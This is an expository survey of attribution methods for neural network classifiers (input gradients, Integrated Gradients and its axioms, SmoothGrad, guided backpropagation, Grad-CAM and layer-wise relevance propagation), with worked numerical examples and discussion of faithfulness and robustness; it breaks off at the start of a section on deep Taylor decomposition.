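# Attribution methods for neural networks and their use in making classifiers robust and reliable

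## What is an attribution, and what would make one reliable?

An attribution method takes a neural network and one of its outputs, and gives every input feature, or every internal activation, a number for how much it mattered to that output. When a network labels a photograph "cow", for example, the input features are the photograph's pixels. Their attributions, laid out in the shape of the photograph, form an attribution map, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colouring, in which red marks pixels that raise the score for "cow" and blue marks pixels that lower it. Many papers call the map a saliency map, and some call the individual numbers relevance, importance or contribution.

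Attribution is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places it alongside other approaches, including behavioural testing, the search for human concepts inside a network, and the mechanistic study of its internal computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features, so an attribution map for one photograph does not show how the network treats another.

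### A classifier as arithmetic

A neural network classifier assigns inputs to classes through many simple arithmetic steps. It receives a photograph as a list of pixel brightness values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative results with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as inputs and processes in the same way with its own weights. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the correct labels score higher.

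A large network has many millions of weights, so reading them one by one explains very little. The input gradient is far easier to use. It measures how fast a chosen output, normally a logit, changes with each input feature. If the gradient for a pixel is 3, a tiny increase in that pixel's brightness raises the logit by three times as much. One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel.

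As long as no ReLU switches between passing a number and blocking it, a ReLU network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, therefore treat such networks as collections of linear functions, each valid in its own neighbourhood of inputs. For example, the two-unit network f = 3·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals 3a + b wherever a and b are both positive. If a falls below zero, the first term becomes zero and the gradient for a drops from 3 to 0.

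### Sensitivity and contribution

Which feature matters more can depend on whether we measure sensitivity or contribution. Suppose f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, so the output is 13. A small change in a moves the output three times as far as the same change in b, so a matters more by sensitivity. But a supplies only 3 of the 13 points and b supplies 10, so b matters more by contribution.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first. The next dollar should still go into the second, because it would return 10 dollars there and only 1.05 in the first. An investor might reasonably want to know both facts, and would lose money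 by confusing them.

Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, illustrates the difference with sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) when both inputs are zero. The gradient is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, although the cosine term supplies the entire output. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The study uses "attribution" only for contribution, while Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, even though both concern a single input.

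A single map cannot, in general, do both jobs. Within a neighbourhood where the network is linear, the gradient is the same at every point, so a map of sensitivities stays fixed there. The output varies from point to point, and a fixed set of numbers cannot add up to a varying total. Srinivas and Fleuret prove the stronger result that no map can in general stay fixed in this way and also let a reader recover the output, even if the reader may combine the map and the input by any formula instead of simple addition. This is because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and one bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a map contains only D.

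### The starting point of a contribution

Dividing 13 into 3 and 10 assumed that both features started from zero. The reference input from which a method measures contributions is called the baseline. If b is normally near 9 in the data, we could use a = 0, b = 9 as the baseline instead. Then a contributes 3 and b only 1, so the ranking reverses even though the function and the input are unchanged. The property called completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, which must equal the output minus the output at the baseline, so both divisions satisfy it: 3 + 10 = 13 − 0, and 3 + 1 = 13 − 9.

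For images, common baselines include an all-black picture, the average of the data, an example from the training set and a blurred copy of the input. Each has drawbacks. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black does not change, so it contributes nothing, which is a problem if the picture shows a black cat. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains the tradeoff between using gradients and switching features off altogether. Gradients need no reference value, but they describe only infinitesimal changes. Switching a feature off corresponds to a more natural question, but it requires much more computing and a reference value that is hard to choose.

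Three methods that switch features off serve as standard points of comparison in experiments.

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time, for example with a grey square, and runs the network again. The drop in the score is the attribution of the covered part. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied this method to image networks in 2014.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method switches off random selections of words or image patches and records the classifier's output for each altered input. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

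*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the model's average output and reveals the features one at a time. SHAP credits each feature with the resulting change in expected output, averaged over all possible orders of revealing them. These credits, called Shapley values in game theory, sum to the difference between the actual output and the average one.

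For a linear function, the choice among such methods hardly matters, because removing a feature has the same effect whatever the values of the other features. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and the four gradient-based methods in their study give the same attributions in that case. The methods can differ when features are multiplied together. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁·x₂ with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives each feature an attribution of 1, and the attributions sum to 2 for an output of 1. Another method changes the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives each feature one half, because the whole change in output occurs when the second feature is changed, and each feature is second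 in half of the orders. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, produces the same attributions for both baselines. So two methods, or one method with two baselines, can give different attributions for the same prediction even when both calculations are correct.

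Photographs are much closer to the product than to the sum. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a picture of a bicycle survives the loss of any single pixel, but less easily the loss of all the pixels in a wheel. We therefore can't work out the importance of the wheel from the importance of each pixel on its own. Ancona and colleagues saw this effect when they covered parts of one photograph with grey patches of several sizes. The attribution map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large.

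### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A map that highlights the grass is then correct, even though almost everyone would find a map that highlights the cow more convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

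Researchers often score plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those of human annotators, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. This score is easy to compute, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject it as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human annotations also record what a model should use, whereas an attribution has to explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones.

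Explanations can also help people at their work without showing how the model reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would contain no information about which words the model had used.

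That leaves indirect tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg find rely on three assumptions. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Others rely on a model reasoning similarly on similar inputs that lead to similar outputs. Tests that erase the highlighted features and measure the change in the prediction rely on features contributing independently, which is false for x₁·x₂. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that these assumptions are true. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they call for degrees of faithfulness, stated for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Six years later, measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models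 with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Three meanings of robustness

The word "robust" in this literature can refer to a prediction under attack, to a prediction in new surroundings, or to the attribution map.

An adversarial example is a real input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Adversarial robustness is the stability of the prediction under such changes. An attacker can use the gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to each input, to find the direction in which to change each pixel. In 3a + b, raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a different label.

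A network can fail without an attacker if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended task, and that shortcut disappears. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Similarly, real networks that rely on grass to recognize cows do well on pasture but fail on cows at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify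 the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. The usual accuracy test does not involve such a shift, because researchers split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so any shortcut appears in both. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older technique than deep networks, to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. They then used LIME to show that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

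Finally, attribution robustness is the stability of the map under small changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey report that raw gradient maps are unstable in practice, and the two-unit network from earlier shows how this can happen. When a moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the output of 3·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) changes by 0.03, but the gradient for a drops from 3 to 0. Stability alone isn't enough to make an attribution reliable, because a procedure that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable.

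Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. For example, a network that relies on grass to classify images may withstand every invisible change to their pixels and still misclassify images taken at a beach.

### From reading attributions to using them

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that insight into an untrustworthy model could make it trustworthy. In the newsgroup example, a person reads the explanation, sees that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and cleans the data. Removing the headers was not enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters, which would not carry over to new data either.

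This kind of debugging led to the more ambitious idea that, if attributions show which features a network uses, they could also help make it use better ones. Software might raise an alarm when a map looks wrong, blank out the parts of an input that score low, or penalise the network during training for attributions that fall outside the object. These uses all require faithful attributions. If the network relies on grass but its map highlights the cow, nobody can tell from the map that anything needs correcting. Training that rewards maps for covering the cow can also produce plausible maps even if the network still uses the grass. Testing the network on pictures of cows on beaches would help show whether it does.

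## How do gradient-based methods score the input features?

Gradient-based attribution methods all start from the backward pass that computes the input gradient. Some use the gradient directly, while others average it over many versions of the input or change the rules of the backward pass.

### The input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is S = w·I + b. I is the list of pixel values, w the list of weights and b the bias, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function in the neighbourhood of a given photograph I₀. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

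w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Each pixel in a colour photograph has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's attribution.

They tested the maps in the 2013 localisation challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where entrants had to name an object and draw a box around it. Their network had been trained on labels but not boxes. To find the object's outline, they ran a colour-based segmentation program that started from the pixels with the highest and lowest attributions. With five guesses per photograph, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained with boxes. The gradients evidently carry information about where an object is, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

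The maps are also noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe bright pixels that seem randomly scattered across the picture. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can look almost black unless the software caps the extreme values. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the noise may be faithful to the network, which might really depend on those scattered pixels.

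### Gradient times input

The gradient measures sensitivity. To estimate contribution instead, we can multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 and 10, which are the two terms of the sum. In a ReLU network without biases, the products always sum to the output, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. With biases, the two generally differ. Sarpong and Commey note that on networks without biases, the method coincides with one of the rules of relevance propagation.

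Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. If zero encodes black, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever its gradient, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

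Multiplying by the input doesn't help where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-unit example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. But x is the only input, so it must account for the whole change from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. A real class score can also saturate once a picture contains ample evidence for the class, and the gradient is then close to 0 even for the features that produced the score.

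### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Call the baseline x′ and move from it to x in a straight line. After a fraction α of the journey, the network's input is x′ + α(x − x′). During the next small step dα, feature i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, which changes the output by that amount times the derivative at that point. Integrated Gradients credits feature i with this change, and adds up the credits over the whole journey:

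IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At each step along the path from x′ to x, the credits of all the features add up to the change in the output. Over the whole path, they therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

In the saturation example, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 until 2α reaches 1, at α = ½, and 0 afterwards. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

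For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, the example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions don't add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires, m is too small.

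The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a bug in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. They noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours, and traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### The axioms and what they prove

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a flaw in the attribution method from a flaw in the network, or from the odd effects of feeding the network altered pictures. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this at x = 2. *Implementation invariance*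 requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if their internal weights differ. Integrated Gradients satisfies both of these axioms and a third, *completeness*.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) repairs a gap in the completeness proof. The original proof requires only that the function have a gradient almost everywhere. The function max(x₁, x₂) meets this condition, but it has no gradient anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The repaired proof covers functions of limited steepness, which include common deep networks, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

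The 2017 paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique. The first part of the claim is that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions, and dummy means that a feature that never affects the output gets zero. The second part is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features receive equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

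Neither claim holds as stated. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the claim about path methods to a theorem on sharing the cost of a joint project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem covers only paths on which no feature moves away from its final value, or averages over such paths. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so a path that doubles back satisfies the same four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as features move from baseline to input.

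Even then, Shapley values are still an option, because they average over paths that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each feature one half, just as with x₁·x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

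Lerma and Lucas point out that the definition of symmetry imposes nothing on two features with different values. A method can therefore follow a curve when the values differ and the straight line otherwise. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it in practice, but it refutes the theorem. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the original result as proven.

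Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Method*, give four sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients:

- Among methods that use one steady path, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and gives the same attributions after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, invariance to units and proportionality. Proportionality means that, if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution from a zero baseline is proportional to its value.
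- It is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Under symmetric monotonicity, a feature with a steeper effect on the output throughout the region between baseline and input never receives less credit per unit of change. For ReLU networks, the proof needs a slightly stronger set of axioms.
- For smooth functions, it is the only method that divides products of powers by their exponents and extends this rule continuously to other functions. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ receives 100/101 of the output and x₂ receives 1/101, whereas Shapley values give them half each.

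These theorems are sound, but the choice of method still depends on which axioms one accepts. Someone who thinks both features deserve equal credit for min(x₁, x₂) has no reason to accept symmetric monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and think a single best method is unlikely. All four results also assume a given baseline. Finally, an impossibility theorem limits what any complete and linear method can reveal about a network's behaviour.

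For a linear function, the axioms allow only one attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy equals the gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder that comes from the function's curvature. Their bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, and a photograph has many thousands. The bound also assumes that attributions barely change when the function's values barely change. Integrated Gradients doesn't guarantee this, because a ripple in the function can have steep slopes even if it barely changes the output.

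### Choosing a baseline

In the saturation example, the attribution for x = 2 is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5.

On images, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every pixel that matches the baseline, so those pixels get a score of zero. With a black baseline, this happens to the black pixels of a blackbird, an example from Lundstrom and colleagues. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels. A common remedy is to average the maps computed with each baseline.

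Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero. Attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the alteration. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros. No real word corresponds to all zeros, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero is the natural limit as a word's importance decreases.

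*Expected Gradients* avoids choosing a single baseline. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, typically photographs from the training set:

EGᵢ(x) = average of IGᵢ(x, x′) over baselines x′ drawn from the data

The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. If 0 and 1.5 are equally likely baselines in the saturation example, x = 2 receives an attribution of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which equals f(2) − (f(0) + f(1.5))/2 = 1 − (0 + 1)/2.

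A black pixel can now have a nonzero attribution, because most photographs have something brighter in that position. But for a linear function, the attribution is the weight times the difference between the pixel and its average value in the data, so a pixel of exactly average brightness still gets zero, however large its weight is. The intermediate points on each path are also blends of two photographs, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

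### Choosing a path

Lerma and Lucas show how the path affects the attributions, using the product x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If we draw the path in a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature one half, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ one third and x₂ two thirds. Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, so we can't use completeness to decide which path is better.

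To reduce noise, researchers have mostly proposed other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network and the input so that less noise accumulates. Another method, which Lundstrom and colleagues describe, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* treats the space of inputs as a curved surface and follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on that surface. However, methods whose path depends on the network generally violate linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of two networks need not equal the sum of their attributions.

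### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that noisy maps come from gradients that fluctuate over tiny distances. They took a photograph, moved a short way towards a copy that looked identical to a person, and plotted the gradient for one pixel along the way. It changed considerably, although the network classified every picture on the route correctly. They therefore add random noise to the photograph n times and average the resulting maps:

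SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M is the map of any gradient-based method, and the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Averaging smooths the jump in the gradient of the earlier network, 3·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). With σ = 0.1, the averaged gradient for a drops from about 1.62 to 1.38 as a goes from 0.01 to −0.01, while the plain gradient drops from 3 to 0.

In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The researchers inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This is evidence only that the maps are plausible, because the researchers had no correct maps to compare them with and judged coherence partly by whether the highlights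 fell on the object. They present their explanation of the noise in plain gradient maps as a conjecture.

Averaging the plain gradient over nearby inputs does little to fix saturation. In the example at x = 2, with σ = 0.4, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU passes a signal back only if its own input was positive in the forward pass. An earlier method, the DeconvNet of Zeiler and Fergus, ignores the forward input and passes back only positive signals. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes guided backpropagation as a combination of the two. If z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and g is the signal that arrives from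 the layer above, the rules are:

- ordinary gradient: pass g if z > 0
- DeconvNet: pass g if g > 0
- guided backpropagation: pass g if z > 0 and g > 0

Guided backpropagation aims to keep only the input features that increase the output. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, reports that it produces cleaner images than DeconvNet.

However, discarding the negative signals can make the result wrong. For positive x, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) equals −x, so its gradient is −1. Guided backpropagation keeps the +1 from the first unit and discards the −2 from the second, so it assigns +1 to a feature that lowers the output. The single-unit network −ReLU(x) computes the same function, but guided backpropagation assigns 0 to its input, so the method violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it also violates sensitivity, because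 it gives 0 in the saturation example, as the gradient does.

Smilkov and colleagues compared attribution methods on photographs and found that guided backpropagation drew the sharpest maps but often failed on pictures with a uniform background. It was also the worst at separating two objects in the same picture. Later tests found that its maps change little when random weights replace the trained ones.

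### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of activations that shows where its pattern occurs. By the last such layer, the patterns can be as complex as a wheel or an ear, and the grid still preserves their rough position. Grad-CAM weights each filter by its average gradient and adds up the grids:

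aₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ × Aₖ)

Aₖ is the grid of filter k and S is the class score. Suppose one filter has an activation of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5, so the map shows 4 × 0.5 = 2 there. Another filter has an activation of 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −1, which gives −3. The final ReLU turns this into 0, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

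The result is a smooth patch of colour over a region. If the grid has 14 by 14 cells and the photograph 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, so fine detail is lost. An activation can also depend on pixels well outside its own square. Averaging the gradients can hide a filter's effect. If a filter's gradient is +1 in half the positions and −1 in the other half, its weight is 0 and it adds nothing to the map. To recover the detail, *Grad-CAM* combines its maps with finer pixel-level ones, such as those of guided backpropagation, but this reintroduces that method's faults.

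### The cost of a map

The methods differ widely in how often they run the network. For one map of one class score, typical costs are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, as far as the last convolutional layer |
| SmoothGrad on the input gradient | about 50 | about 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, one baseline | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
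| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 40 to 600 | 40 to 600 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 per random sample | 1 per random sample |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients (50 copies, 100 points) | 5,000 | 5,000 |

For each sample, Expected Gradients can use a new baseline and a random point on the line between that baseline and the input, so it doesn't need to compute a full integral for every baseline. By comparison, computing Shapley values for a 100-by-100-pixel image takes about 10,000 forward passes for a single ordering of the pixels.

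Integrated Gradients can process its points in parallel because they lie on a straight line that is known in advance. A path that adapts to the gradient must be computed one step at a time, so it takes longer even with the same number of passes.

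## How does relevance propagation pass an output back through the layers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides a network's output among its inputs. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its logit. The method splits that amount among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats the split layer by layer until it reaches the input. This takes one backward pass, so an LRP map needs about as much computation as an input gradient.

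### Conservation and the basic rule

LRP's central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

Here i indexes the units of one layer and j the units of the layer above. Because the total starts as the logit, the pixel attributions also add up to the logit.

Many divisions satisfy this requirement, so LRP needs a rule to choose one. Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ, and unit j multiplies it by the weight wᵢⱼ. The contribution of i to j is then aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule, or LRP-0, divides the relevance of j in proportion to these contributions:

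Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ

If the bias bⱼ is zero, the shares add up to 1. Otherwise the bias takes a share, which never reaches the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Bach and colleagues count the bias as an extra unit, so the total still balances. Other options are to spread the bias's share equally over the inputs or to leave the bias out of the calculation.

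A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

At x = (2, 1), we get h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and y = 2. The contributions to y are 3 and −1, so the basic rule gives h₁ a relevance of 3/2 × 2 = 3 and h₂ a relevance of −1/2 × 2 = −1. x₁ and x₂ contributed 2 and 1 to h₁, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They contributed 2 and −1 to h₂, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In total, x₁ receives 2 − 2 = 0 and x₂ receives 1 + 1 = 2.

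Near this input, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so gradient times input also gives (0, 2). The two methods agree on every ReLU network. To see why, suppose each unit j has relevance aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to aⱼ. This is true of the output unit, whose gradient is 1. For an active ReLU, aⱼ equals zⱼ, so dividing by zⱼ cancels the activation and leaves Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, summed over the active units. By the chain rule, that sum is gᵢ, so the same argument applies to the next layer down, and so on to the input. The basic rule therefore has the same noise as the gradient, which is one reason for using other rules.

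### Epsilon, gamma and positive-only rules

The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 100 and −99, the sum is 1, and the two inputs get 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

This reduces the extreme shares, at the cost of a little relevance that ε absorbs. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections:

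Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

Here w⁺ equals w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule (apart from biases), and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule, or z-plus rule, which ignores negative weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ × Rⱼ

In the example, only h₁ has a positive weight into y, so the positive-only rule gives it the whole relevance of 2. The inputs then share this in the ratio 2 to 1. The four rules produce these attributions for the same prediction:

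| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 (exaggerated) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 16/15 | 14/15 | 2 |
| Positive-only | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The basic, gamma and positive-only rules all conserve relevance here, but they don't all rank the same input first. The positive-only rule ranks x₁ first, although raising x₁ from 2 to 2.5 leaves y at 2. Setting x₁ to zero does lower y from 2 to 1, but setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 0, so occlusion ranks x₂ first. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also rank x₂ first, with attributions of (0, 2) and (0.5, 1.5) respectively.

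Researchers often use different rules in different layers. For image networks, they commonly apply the positive-only or gamma rule in the lower, convolutional layers, where gradients are noisiest, and the basic or epsilon rule nearer the output. The upper layers need a rule that keeps negative evidence, because the positive-only rule used alone produces nearly the same map for every class.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, find no principled way to choose among the rules. They quote advice from a 2019 overview of LRP to inspect the layers and ask people what kind of explanation they understand best. Choosing a rule by what people understand best favours plausible maps, whether or not they are faithful.

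### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) proposed a mathematical justification for such rules. Suppose we know a root point x̃, an input at which the function is zero. If the function is linear between x̃ and x, its value at x divides exactly among the features:

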